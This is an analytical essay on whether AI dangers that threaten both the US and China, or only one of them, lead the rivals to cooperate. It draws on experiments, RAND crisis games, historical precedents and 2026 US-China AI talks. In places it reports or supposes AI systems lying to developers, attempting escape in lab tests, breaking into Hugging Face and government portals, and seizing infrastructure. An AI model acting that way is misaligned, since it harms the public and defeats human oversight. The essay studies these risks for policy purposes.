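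Suppose that, in a variant of Milinski's game, five players have paid €20 each and the sixth can refuse to pay. Refusing makes the group fail, but it also earns that player a prize if the disaster does not occur. When the chance of disaster is 90%, the prize would have to be more than €160, four times the money each player started with, to make refusing worthwhile. When the chance is 50%, any prize would be enough. The risk of disaster can therefore outweigh a large one-sided gain only when disaster is very likely. The dispute over how probable loss of control is would then affect how tempted governments are to race, as well as how frightened they are.

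The experiments also leave out fear of the other players. A student who pays too much into the common fund loses only a few euros, whereas a government that slows down may face a stronger rival for decades. The small stakes probably make cooperation easier in this respect, although players might also take more care if they were trying to save their countries rather than €40.

Students playing among anonymous strangers are not a close substitute for governments. We can learn more from these experiments about how the structure of a problem affects behaviour than about what percentage of real governments would cooperate.

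### One cyberattack with three possible culprits

Crisis games can include the rivalry that these experiments leave out. In RAND's two-hour exercises, players act as the US president's most senior national security advisers. According to RAND's Rich Girven, the organization ran them 52 times in about a year, using nine scenarios.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of the scenario most relevant to shared and one-sided harm. The scenario starts with an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the players are not told who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own.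 The agents have spread through computer networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, and they have not said what they want.

The players wanted to respond very differently depending on who they thought was responsible:

- If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also prevent China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
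- If it was a terrorist group, they thought the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

This is the most direct support for the central hypothesis from any of these games. Deaths and damage were the same in each case, so the players' response changed with their belief about the cause. The players knew from the start that other countries had also been attacked, but this shared harm was not enough to keep them from considering a confrontation with China before they could rule it out as the attacker.

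A mistake could have been disastrous, because the players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly prepare its forces to confront China while asking Chinese engineers to help shut down infected networks. Even if Washington later discovered its error, Beijing might not believe the explanation. But the players identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots. These would give investigators time to find the cause without committing the government to a confrontation.

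Uncertainty made the players more aggressive. They feared further attacks and said that not knowing whether more would come pushed them towards stronger action, even if it was disruptive. A government might therefore be most likely to act against a rival when it knows least about who is to blame.

The rivalry between states continued even after the players learned that the attackers were rogue AI agents. The players wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. They also wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack had been an accident. If the agents had come from a Chinese laboratory, American officials might have needed China's help while blaming it for the disaster. Chinese officials would have been in the same position if the agents had come from an American laboratory.

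Players in all four runs said that cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI. They proposed setting up a back channel in advance, so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the danger. In one run, players pointed out that the agents might have compromised ordinary telecommunications by the time of an emergency. A government that waited until then to contact its rival might no longer have a secure way to do so.

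### How much weight the cyberattack exercise can bear

Fifty people took part in the four runs, according to Smith and colleagues. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The most experienced group consisted of three current or former senior officials and eight current or former government staff.

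None of the players represented China, so when they recommended cooperation, nobody on the other side could refuse, demand a concession or suspect a trick. Real Chinese leaders might wonder whether the story of a rogue AI was cover for an American cyberattack, especially if Washington asked them to shut down their networks. The exercise therefore shows that some Americans would want to cooperate, but not that the two governments would succeed.

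The scenario also made attribution much easier than it might be in reality. After a week, the players received confirmation that AI agents had carried out the attack, and they had no reason to doubt it. In a real crisis, intelligence agencies might disagree, or the evidence might come from a company that wanted to avoid blame. RAND planned further runs in which players might have better tools for attribution. These runs could show whether such tools reduce the risk of confrontation.

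All the groups discussed several possible culprits, so the players could see what distinction they were supposed to make. The facilitator and the prepared options may also have influenced them. The researchers did not assign some groups a Chinese attack and others a rogue AI and then compare their decisions. The exercise produced four sets of similar arguments from knowledgeable people, which is useful but much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

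### Other dangers and other countries

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes exercises in which three groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety restrictions.

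The ministers initially had some influence over FlowGPT, the model the criminals were using, because a government supported its developer. Once the competitor's model was available, restricting FlowGPT would no longer have been enough, which is an example of the weakest-link problem. The officials also had to consider when a growing number of cyberattacks became a national crisis rather than a routine problem. If two rival governments answered differently, one might ask for urgent cooperation while the other saw nothing unusual.

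A RAND exercise on biological weapons led to proposals for better monitoring of how dangerous capabilities spread, earlier warning of disease outbreaks, and more intelligence and counterintelligence (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*). Rivals could share warnings about a new disease fairly easily, but sharing intelligence would be much harder because some of their spies would be watching each other. So even when a danger threatens both countries, a government might prefer some defences that require no cooperation and could make its rival more suspicious.

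The Institute for Security and Technology's crisis game *Responding to the Unknown* combined a shared danger with a possible attack by a foreign state. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, then saw signs of foreign interference and learned that the laboratory might have developed AGI. A loss of control would be a reason to warn other countries, but interference would be a reason to keep secrets from them. The possible arrival of AGI would make both decisions more urgent.

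Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to develop extremely powerful AI, gives players more opportunity to compete. They represent governments, including those of the United States and China, and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. International agreements recurred in these games, but so did doubts about whether the agreements would last.

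In Intelligence Rising, somebody plays the rival and can resist a proposal, which could not happen in RAND's cyberattack exercise. However, much of the evidence from Intelligence Rising comes from what the facilitators remembered and thought important. They also ran the games, so their expectations about AI may have affected both what happened and how they interpreted it.

### A workshop in a country outside the race

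Countries that cannot win an AI race may see the dangers differently from those that can. In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and representatives of AI companies. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five possible situations in 2030 and a suggested response to each.

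| Scenario | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stall: AI is about as capable as today but easier to control | Misuse | Promote the use of AI and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious precipice: AI is more capable but short of AGI | Economic disruption and gradual disempowerment | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition: two or more actors control superintelligences | A very fast war fought with AI | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
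| Hyperpower: one actor controls the only superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI: nobody can control a superintelligence | Human extinction | Cooperate internationally to prevent anyone from building one |

The last three rows do not fit a simple division between dangers that unite states and dangers that divide them. Hyperpower is a one-sided catastrophe, yet the suggested response is cooperation, as it is for a rogue superintelligence. This makes sense for Canada, which has little chance of controlling the only superintelligence. It has nothing to gain from a race to build it and would be at the mercy of the winner, whether American or Chinese. A government that expected to win might find the recommendation less attractive.

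The table also recommends what governments should do rather than predicting what they would do. Cass-Beggs and da Mota acknowledge that the leading AI powers may be unwilling to cooperate, and they advise other countries to prepare agreements that those powers could join later. They also allow for the possibility that states will continue to threaten each other, and suggest considering rules to make sabotage and retaliation predictable, so that an attack on a rival's AI project would be less likely to start a war.

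The organisers chose the five scenarios from 30 combinations of how fast AI improves, whether people can control it and how many developers lead the field. They focused on extreme cases that governments tend to neglect. They included a controllable superintelligence, though they thought human control highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for one. Participants received a background paper beforehand. The workshop is therefore better evidence of which dangers people think governments should prepare for than of what those people would do in a crisis.

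### Where the experiments and games disagree

Cooperation against a shared danger looks much harder in the experiments than in the RAND exercise. Half of Milinski's groups failed to prevent a loss that was 90% likely, but players in all four RAND groups wanted to work with China against a rogue AI.

The timing of the danger may explain part of this difference. Milinski's players had to give up money to prevent something that had not yet happened, and they could hope that others would pay instead. RAND's players faced an attack that was already under way, so they could not save money by waiting and had no reason to doubt that the danger was real. Governments might therefore cooperate readily in an AI emergency after failing to take steps that would have prevented it.

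Cooperation also required more of the students, because one who paid €20 went home with €20 less. A RAND player could recommend an alliance with China without offering anything in return or defending the decision to Congress. RAND's players might have behaved more like the students if they had been asked to close their own country's most advanced AI projects while other players represented a Chinese government that might keep its projects running.

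The two methods produced more similar results on communication. Pledges seemed to help Tavoni's groups, and RAND's players wanted a channel to Beijing set up before a crisis began. But the students in Tavoni's groups could check each other's payments after every round, and most had no reason to think another player wanted to harm them. A telephone line between two governments would not provide that evidence or goodwill, though it might give officials a few hours to ask whether an attack was deliberate before they decided whether to respond.

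## What states did after earlier disasters and near-disasters

In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In June 1963, they agreed to set up an emergency line between their leaders. Some people hope that a frightening but survivable AI disaster would push the United States and China towards agreement in the same way. Five well-known cases give that hope mixed support.

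| Event | Who suffered | Who got the blame | What states agreed | How soon | Earlier groundwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombings, 1945 | Japan | No rival, but only the United States had the bomb | A UN commission, but no controls | Never | None between the rivals |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Few people, though both sides came close to ruin | Each side blamed the other | A hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests | 8 and 9 months | Talks since the mid-1950s |
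| Chernobyl, 1986 | The Soviet Union most, then much of Europe | The Soviet government | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months | International guidelines from 1984 |
| Attacks of September 2001 | Mainly the United States | Al-Qaeda | Security Council resolutions 1373 and 1540 | 17 days and 31 months | A 1999 convention on terrorist financing |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Everyone | Disputed | Revised health regulations and a pandemic agreement | Over 4 and 5 years | Health regulations revised in 2005 |

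### The atomic bomb and the Baruch Plan

When the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, it had atomic weapons and its emerging rival, the Soviet Union, did not. Neither country had been harmed by the bombs. That December, Soviet diplomats surprised the American secretary of state by accepting a UN commission on atomic energy, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. But they insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters, because the Soviet Union had a veto there.

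An American committee then proposed an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the facilities and materials needed to make a bomb. The committee left out punishments because they might have suggested that it distrusted Moscow. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN in June 1946, added "immediate and certain" punishment that no veto could block. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban nuclear weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards, the reverse of the American order.

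The American and Soviet governments each wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until controls were working. It was rapidly demobilising its army and feared the Soviet troops in Europe. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, long before he saw Baruch's proposal. In November 1946, he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent inspection bodies after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* interprets this as an attempt to deny the Americans a political victory rather than a sign that Stalin wanted a deal. At the end of December, the commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes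 to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko still objected to losing the veto, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, so the plan had no chance in the Security Council. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

Of the five cases, this one most resembles a decisive advantage in AI. One state held a weapon its rival lacked, and the rival chose to catch up. The outcome fits the central hypothesis, but hostility between the two governments could explain it equally well. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its policies without any outside interference or control. A government with that attitude might have refused inspectors even if the danger had been entirely shared.

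### The Cuban missile crisis, the hotline and the test ban

By October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, and neither could expect to escape a war unharmed. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) reports that messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes took many hours to arrive. At one point, Kennedy's advisers had to guess Soviet intentions from two contradictory letters.

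The idea of a hotline between Washington and Moscow predated the Cuban missile crisis. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Hot Line Agreement Entered Into Force* traces it to talks in 1954 about safeguards against surprise attack, and a direct link had been proposed without success by 1958. The crisis made the idea attractive to both leaders. The United States proposed it again in December 1962, and the Soviet Union accepted the following April. It also helped that neither side had to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

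The hotline later carried threats as well as reassurance. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the American and Soviet governments exchanged 20 messages on it. President Johnson used it to say that he also wanted a ceasefire. But the Soviet premier warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe", and Johnson moved a fleet closer to Syria. In 1971, Henry Kissinger used the line to keep up pressure on Moscow during a war between India and Pakistan. Miller still considers the hotline a worthwhile insurance policy.

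The test ban had taken even longer. The Soviet Union first proposed one in 1955, and from late 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped full-scale nuclear tests for nearly three years while they negotiated. The talks kept failing over inspections (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). American military leaders feared the Soviet Union would cheat, and Soviet leaders feared inspectors would spy. After the missile crisis, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections, but the United States wanted more.

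In July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow a few inspections and suggested banning nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which would avoid the need for inspections. He had rejected a similar proposal in 1961. This time, the negotiators finished in ten days. To win the support of his military chiefs, Kennedy promised them an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for weapons laboratories. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, which harmed everybody, but the competition for better weapons continued. It also weakened public pressure for a complete ban.

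Fallout had alarmed the public well before the Cuban missile crisis. The Nuclear Museum points to the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, which caused the worst radiological disaster in the country's history. The crisis may therefore be only one reason for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

Of these five cases, the contrast between 1946 and 1963 is the best evidence for the central hypothesis. The rivals and the weapon were the same, but by 1963 both sides faced the danger instead of only one. Stalin had also died, the public had learned about fallout, and negotiators had found a limit they could verify from a distance, so we can't tell how much each change mattered.

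### Chernobyl and the conventions of 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government disclosed the accident almost three days later, only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation and its source was hard to deny.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both superpowers belonged, began work in May. Experts from 62 states met in July and finished two draft treaties in less than four weeks, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). One requires a country to warn its neighbours about an accident that could seriously affect them, and the other makes it easier to ask for and provide emergency help. On 26 September, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, 50 countries signed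 them, including the United States and the Soviet Union. The notification convention took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

The work went quickly partly because the Soviet Union had already helped to write voluntary guidelines on the same subject, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The drafters also left out almost everything that was likely to cause a dispute:

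- The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear powers promised to disclose any that might affect a neighbour.
- A country decides for itself whether an accident is serious enough to report, and can ask other governments to keep its information confidential.
- Neither convention made the Soviet Union pay for the damage. West European governments put their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, but Moscow replied that their restrictions on food had been unnecessary.

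Governments also wanted to protect nuclear power. The IAEA's director, Hans Blix, said its members had "no mood of dismantling" the industry, and many delegations hoped the conventions would restore public confidence in nuclear power. An AI disaster might likewise lead rivals to agree on reporting accidents so that they could keep developing AI.

Two other nuclear accidents did not lead to treaties. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, released very little radiation. The American nuclear industry responded by setting up an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance, and operators around the world copied this model after Chernobyl. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding action plan, perhaps partly because the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gap in the law.

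### The attacks of September 2001

Al-Qaeda's attacks on 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. Seventeen days later, the Security Council, including Russia and China, unanimously passed resolution 1373, which requires every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them a safe haven. In April 2004, resolution 1540 required every country to pass and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups.

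The United States had suffered nearly all of the harm, which alone would have given Russia and China little reason to help. But all three governments feared the type of enemy behind the attacks. Resolution 1373 also didn't define terrorism, so each government could use it against its own opponents. Its drafters could borrow from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing that few states had ratified. Another cause of Resolution 1540 was the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to several countries.

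Cooperation against terrorists did not extend to other issues. In December 2001, the United States announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. In 2003, it invaded Iraq over the objections of Russia, China and several of its allies. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the invasion as an example of officials using a disaster to justify something they already wanted to do, since the Iraqi government had little to do with the September 11 attacks. The book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that nobody should build superintelligence.

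### COVID-19 and the dispute over its origin

COVID-19 caused an estimated 15 to 35 million extra deaths and affected every country. No government obviously gained from it, and each had reason to want outbreaks abroad controlled. Based on how widely the harm was shared and how visible it was, COVID-19 should have produced more cooperation than any of the other four cases.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists cooperated by sharing genetic data on the virus, and they developed vaccines remarkably quickly. Governments cooperated less. Rich countries bought much of the vaccine supply, and COVAX, a programme to distribute vaccines fairly, fell short of its targets. The pandemic threatened every country, but governments still competed for vaccines because they were scarce.

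The United States and China also argued about where the virus came from. Some American officials suspected a laboratory in Wuhan, while a Chinese official suggested that American soldiers might have brought it to the city. Researchers still disagree over whether the virus spread naturally from animals or escaped from a laboratory. Countries revised the World Health Organization's health regulations in 2024 and adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. The organisation cannot enforce the agreement, and the United States is not part of it.

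The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* calls the response to risky virus research especially discouraging. It argues that even a small chance that such research had killed millions of people should have led governments to ban the most dangerous experiments. Few scientists do this work, so governments would have given up little by banning it. In August 2025, the research was continuing largely without restriction around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The dispute over the pandemic's origin may have made a ban harder by turning laboratory safety into a political issue.

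### Which criteria the cases support

In these cases, agreement seems to have depended more on who gained from the danger and what each side would have to give up than on how many people suffered. States agreed quickly when the proposed measure did not affect their military position, as with the hotline, the nuclear accident conventions and resolution 1373. The Baruch Plan, which would have affected the most important weapon in the world, failed. This supports the idea that rivals find it easier to agree on dangers from which neither expects to benefit.

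The evidence is mixed on whether identifying the state responsible for a disaster helps states cooperate. There was clear evidence that the Soviet Union was responsible for the Chernobyl accident, yet the Soviet government signed the 1986 conventions on notification and assistance after nuclear accidents. It had not caused the accident deliberately, and the other signatories did not insist on compensation. The origin of COVID-19 remained uncertain, and the accusations continued, but proof would not necessarily have helped. If investigators had shown that a Chinese laboratory was responsible, American politicians might have demanded damages that the Chinese government would have refused to pay.

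Two cases fit the central hypothesis badly. COVID-19 harmed countries around the world but led to a slow and partial agreement, while the September 11 attacks harmed mostly one country but led to a fast one. The criteria can explain both cases in hindsight, through the competition for vaccines and the shared fear of terrorists, but an explanation made after the fact is weaker evidence than a correct prediction.

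Groundwork mattered in every successful case, though it is not among the seven criteria. Diplomats had discussed a hotline and a test ban for years before the Cuban missile crisis, and the IAEA had guidelines and trusted experts before Chernobyl. But groundwork was not enough after COVID-19, even though the World Health Organization already had regulations, staff and long experience of epidemics.

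Five cases are too few to separate the effects of eight factors, especially when several changed at once. These cases are also famous partly because of what followed them, which makes disasters seem to lead to cooperation more often than they do. States have also signed important agreements without a disaster to prompt them, including the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

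### The dispute over warning shots

People who pin their hopes on a warning shot expect it to convince officials that the gravest AI risks are real. They think the public would demand action, and leaders could make concessions to a rival that would have looked weak a month earlier. In a more cautious version of this argument, the political scientist John Kingdon's theory of policy change holds that major changes become possible for a short time when a problem is impossible to ignore, a workable solution is ready and the politics are favourable.

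The response to ozone depletion is an encouraging example of cooperation between states. Scientists warned about ozone-destroying chemicals in 1974, and chemical companies resisted limits on them for ten years. In 1985, researchers discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later states agreed to limit the chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. By then, the UN had prepared the legal framework, and DuPont, a leading manufacturer, had developed profitable substitutes. An AI company that had to stop developing its most capable systems would have no comparable substitute to sell.

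Greminger, the GCSP director, sees hope for AI talks between Washington and Beijing even without a disaster to prompt them. He cites recent agreements on cybercrime and ocean conservation, which states reached despite worsening relations. Neither agreement required a great power to give up a technology it considered vital to its security.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* presents the opposite case. AI systems have already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and most people have paid little attention. Each time, there was some reason not to worry, such as an artificial test or a low success rate. A slightly more serious incident then seems familiar, and people could get used to each step until an escape attempt succeeds.

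A large disaster might not help either. The supplement argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attack that people could survive, so any survivable disaster would almost certainly involve a weaker system. Governments might then ban that use of AI without restricting the race to superintelligence. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself. If the terrorists had tricked the model into helping them, the companies could say a more intelligent model would have detected the trick.

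An AI disaster would also be difficult to understand. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers identified damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe as the probable cause and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers cannot usually trace bad behaviour to a faulty part, so they retrain the system until the behaviour becomes rare. Governments might therefore not know what to prohibit to prevent a second disaster.

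Even so, the supplement allows that a fairly small AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence, much as the attacks of 2001 led to a war in Iraq, but only if people in several governments already wanted the ban and had a plan ready. Both sides therefore think preparation is essential. They still disagree about whether officials in shock would think first of the danger of AI, the guilt of a rival or the need for better AI of their own. RAND's players considered confronting China before they knew who had attacked them, which is a reason to take the last two possibilities seriously.

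### When a warning shot would work

Advocates of a halt to superintelligence have proposed eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet. The table applies them to two imagined incidents. In one, an AI agent escapes from a company's computers and shuts down power grids in several countries for a week before engineers contain it. In the other, terrorists use an AI model to design a contagious virus and release it. The entries are rough judgements.

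| Condition | What it requires | Escaped AI agent | AI-assisted virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Disputed | Plausible |
| Timely | Governments can still prevent something worse | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Visceral | People feel the harm | Yes | Yes |
| Sudden | The harm arrives within a short time | Yes | Yes |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Less after each smaller incident | Yes |
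| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Fairly likely | Doubtful |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Possible | Doubtful |
| Response available | A workable policy already has influential supporters | Only partly | Yes for biosecurity, less so for AI |

The escaped agent would probably make a strong impression because it would disrupt ordinary life. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, without damaging the pipeline. The company stopped pumping fuel, which led to queues for petrol that many Americans remember. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little impression on people outside the security profession.

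But governments might have months or less to negotiate, because an agent that could shut down several countries' grids might be only a little less capable than one that nobody could contain. Negotiating even the hotline took eight months. A grid shutdown might also not come as a surprise, since milder incidents such as the one at Hugging Face may already have prepared people for worse.

To establish attribution in this case, investigators would have to show that the agent was acting on its own, and both governments would have to accept the finding. The proposed condition requires only that people believe AI was responsible, which is enough to change opinion within one country. For an agreement between rivals, people in both countries must also believe that the other government did not order the attack. None of the eight conditions covers this. Americans who blamed a Chinese company, for example,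 might be furious about AI and still want their own country to build more of it.

Attribution is the weakest point for the virus. A virus might carry no sign that AI had helped to design it. The company that ran the model might have useful records, but it could have deleted them or be reluctant to admit its role. Terrorists could also spread their questions over several accounts, or leave no company records by running an open-weight model on their own computers. The public might never learn that AI had played a part.

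A backlash against AI is also uncertain. Doctors and scientists would probably use AI to track the outbreak and develop a vaccine, so people might come to see AI as part of the solution. Hospitals and emergency measures would take up most of governments' attention, possibly for years, while AI companies continued their work. A pandemic could therefore use up the time available for reaching an agreement on superintelligence.

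Success looks difficult because failing any one condition on the list may be enough to waste a warning shot. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met, all eight would be met only 17% of the time. With three such incidents, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 42%. These numbers are only illustrative, and real incidents would affect each other. An early one might make people indifferent to the next, or lead to institutions that help later, as Three Mile Island did.

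States might respond to the virus much as they did to the attacks of 2001. Within weeks, they could agree to punish anyone who helped such a group and to check orders for synthetic DNA, because neither measure would weaken them against a rival. They would find it harder to agree on limits for AI models. If American companies had the best models for designing a vaccine, the US government would not want to restrict them in the middle of a pandemic, and China would have a new reason to catch up.

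## Which AI dangers the United States and China have been willing to discuss

American and Chinese leaders first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023. By late November 2026, they had agreed that people should control the use of nuclear weapons and that the two governments should have a direct way to report serious AI incidents to each other. American officials also described an understanding that AI should not launch a major military operation by itself. Neither government had agreed to limit how capable its country's AI systems become.

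### The Geneva talks and the nuclear accord

At the 2023 meeting near San Francisco, Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed convinced that the two countries needed an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Officials met in Geneva the following year. The American delegation wanted to talk about runaway AI, but people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed the danger as academic. The Chinese delegation soon turned the conversation to American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

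Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, thinks Chinese leaders were less interested in AGI than Americans were, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. He also says they see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". Better evidence about loss of control might convince them that the danger is real, but it would do little to remove their suspicion of American proposals.

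Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks. He points out that leading Chinese laboratories have complained about lacking computing power. If he is right, the Chinese side had a good reason to talk about chips instead of safety, because a limit on AI could have kept China in second place. Roussel and colleagues' model includes a similar case where the leading state would pause but the state behind it would not. However, Sullivan and Remler are both American, and Chinese officials might describe the meeting differently.

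Biden and Xi reached an agreement in Peru in November 2024. The Los Angeles Times describes it as a promise to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, describes a narrower promise that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The narrower version would still let AI analyse warnings of an attack or advise a president, and a mistake at either stage could contribute to a war.

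An accidental nuclear war would be a disaster for both countries, and the promise required neither of them to give up a weapon, admit inspectors or change its chip policy. Sullivan called the promise "a breaking of the seal". He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it did not seem particularly interested.

### Mythos and the return to talks

In spring 2026, Anthropic introduced a model called Mythos but restricted access to it. People in the AI industry and the US government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and healthcare systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump's state visit to China in May.

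The two governments may have been alarmed about different things. A contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, thinks Beijing feared that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools and deny them to China, leaving Chinese telecommunications, infrastructure and logistics exposed to attacks that China could not match. This gave Beijing a reason to support rules on misuse, crisis communication and the escalation of cyberattacks.

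If this account is right, China returned to the talks partly because of a one-sided danger, the prospect that the United States would have a weapon China lacked. That complicates the central hypothesis. China was too far behind to remove the danger quickly by racing, so talking may have been its best short-term protection. The same contributor also expects Beijing to speed up its own work on AI agents, because Beijing sees them as a chance to overtake the United States.

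China, which had been dismissive in Geneva, was the first to formally announce the talks planned at the May summit. On 19 May, a foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had informally confirmed it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

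That summer, AI agents entered computer systems without permission. Agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report, says that OpenAI's agents also entered several US government websites and that similar reports about other laboratories followed.

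The presidents had already agreed to the dialogue in May, so these incidents cannot have started it. But the incidents showed that an agent could cross a national border without a government's order, which makes an alert system easier to justify. Because the models involved were American, a Chinese official could cite the incidents as evidence that the danger came mainly from the United States. An American official could use them to argue that both countries needed a way to explain accidents.

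### The September summit

On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the talks did not cover chip export controls. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue between the two countries and said it took place within their regular trade consultations.

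Trump and Xi endorsed the plan in Washington later that week. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", set up a communication channel for "SI incidents", and hold another exchange by November.

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or "SI", as its name for artificial intelligence, so the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue is not a negotiation about systems that would outperform people at nearly everything. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and it continued to call the forum an AI dialogue.

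The two presidents wanted different things from the dialogue. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi, at the White House, called for safeguards, while Trump resisted restrictions, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, while Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The governments could still agree on a channel between themselves because it committed neither to the other's view of global rules.

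### Which dangers each government names

In their September statements, both governments refer to risks, benefits and incidents without saying what the risks are. According to China's slightly clearer account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that their countries should make sure AI remained under human control and should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" (translation quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

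Xi's phrase is a notable change from the Geneva talks, but it could refer to systems that escape from laboratories, weapons that choose their own targets, or AI companies that do not answer to the state. It is unclear from the Chinese statement which of these he meant. The statement is evidence that China now accepts human control as a subject for talks, but not that its leaders expect a superintelligence to threaten human survival.

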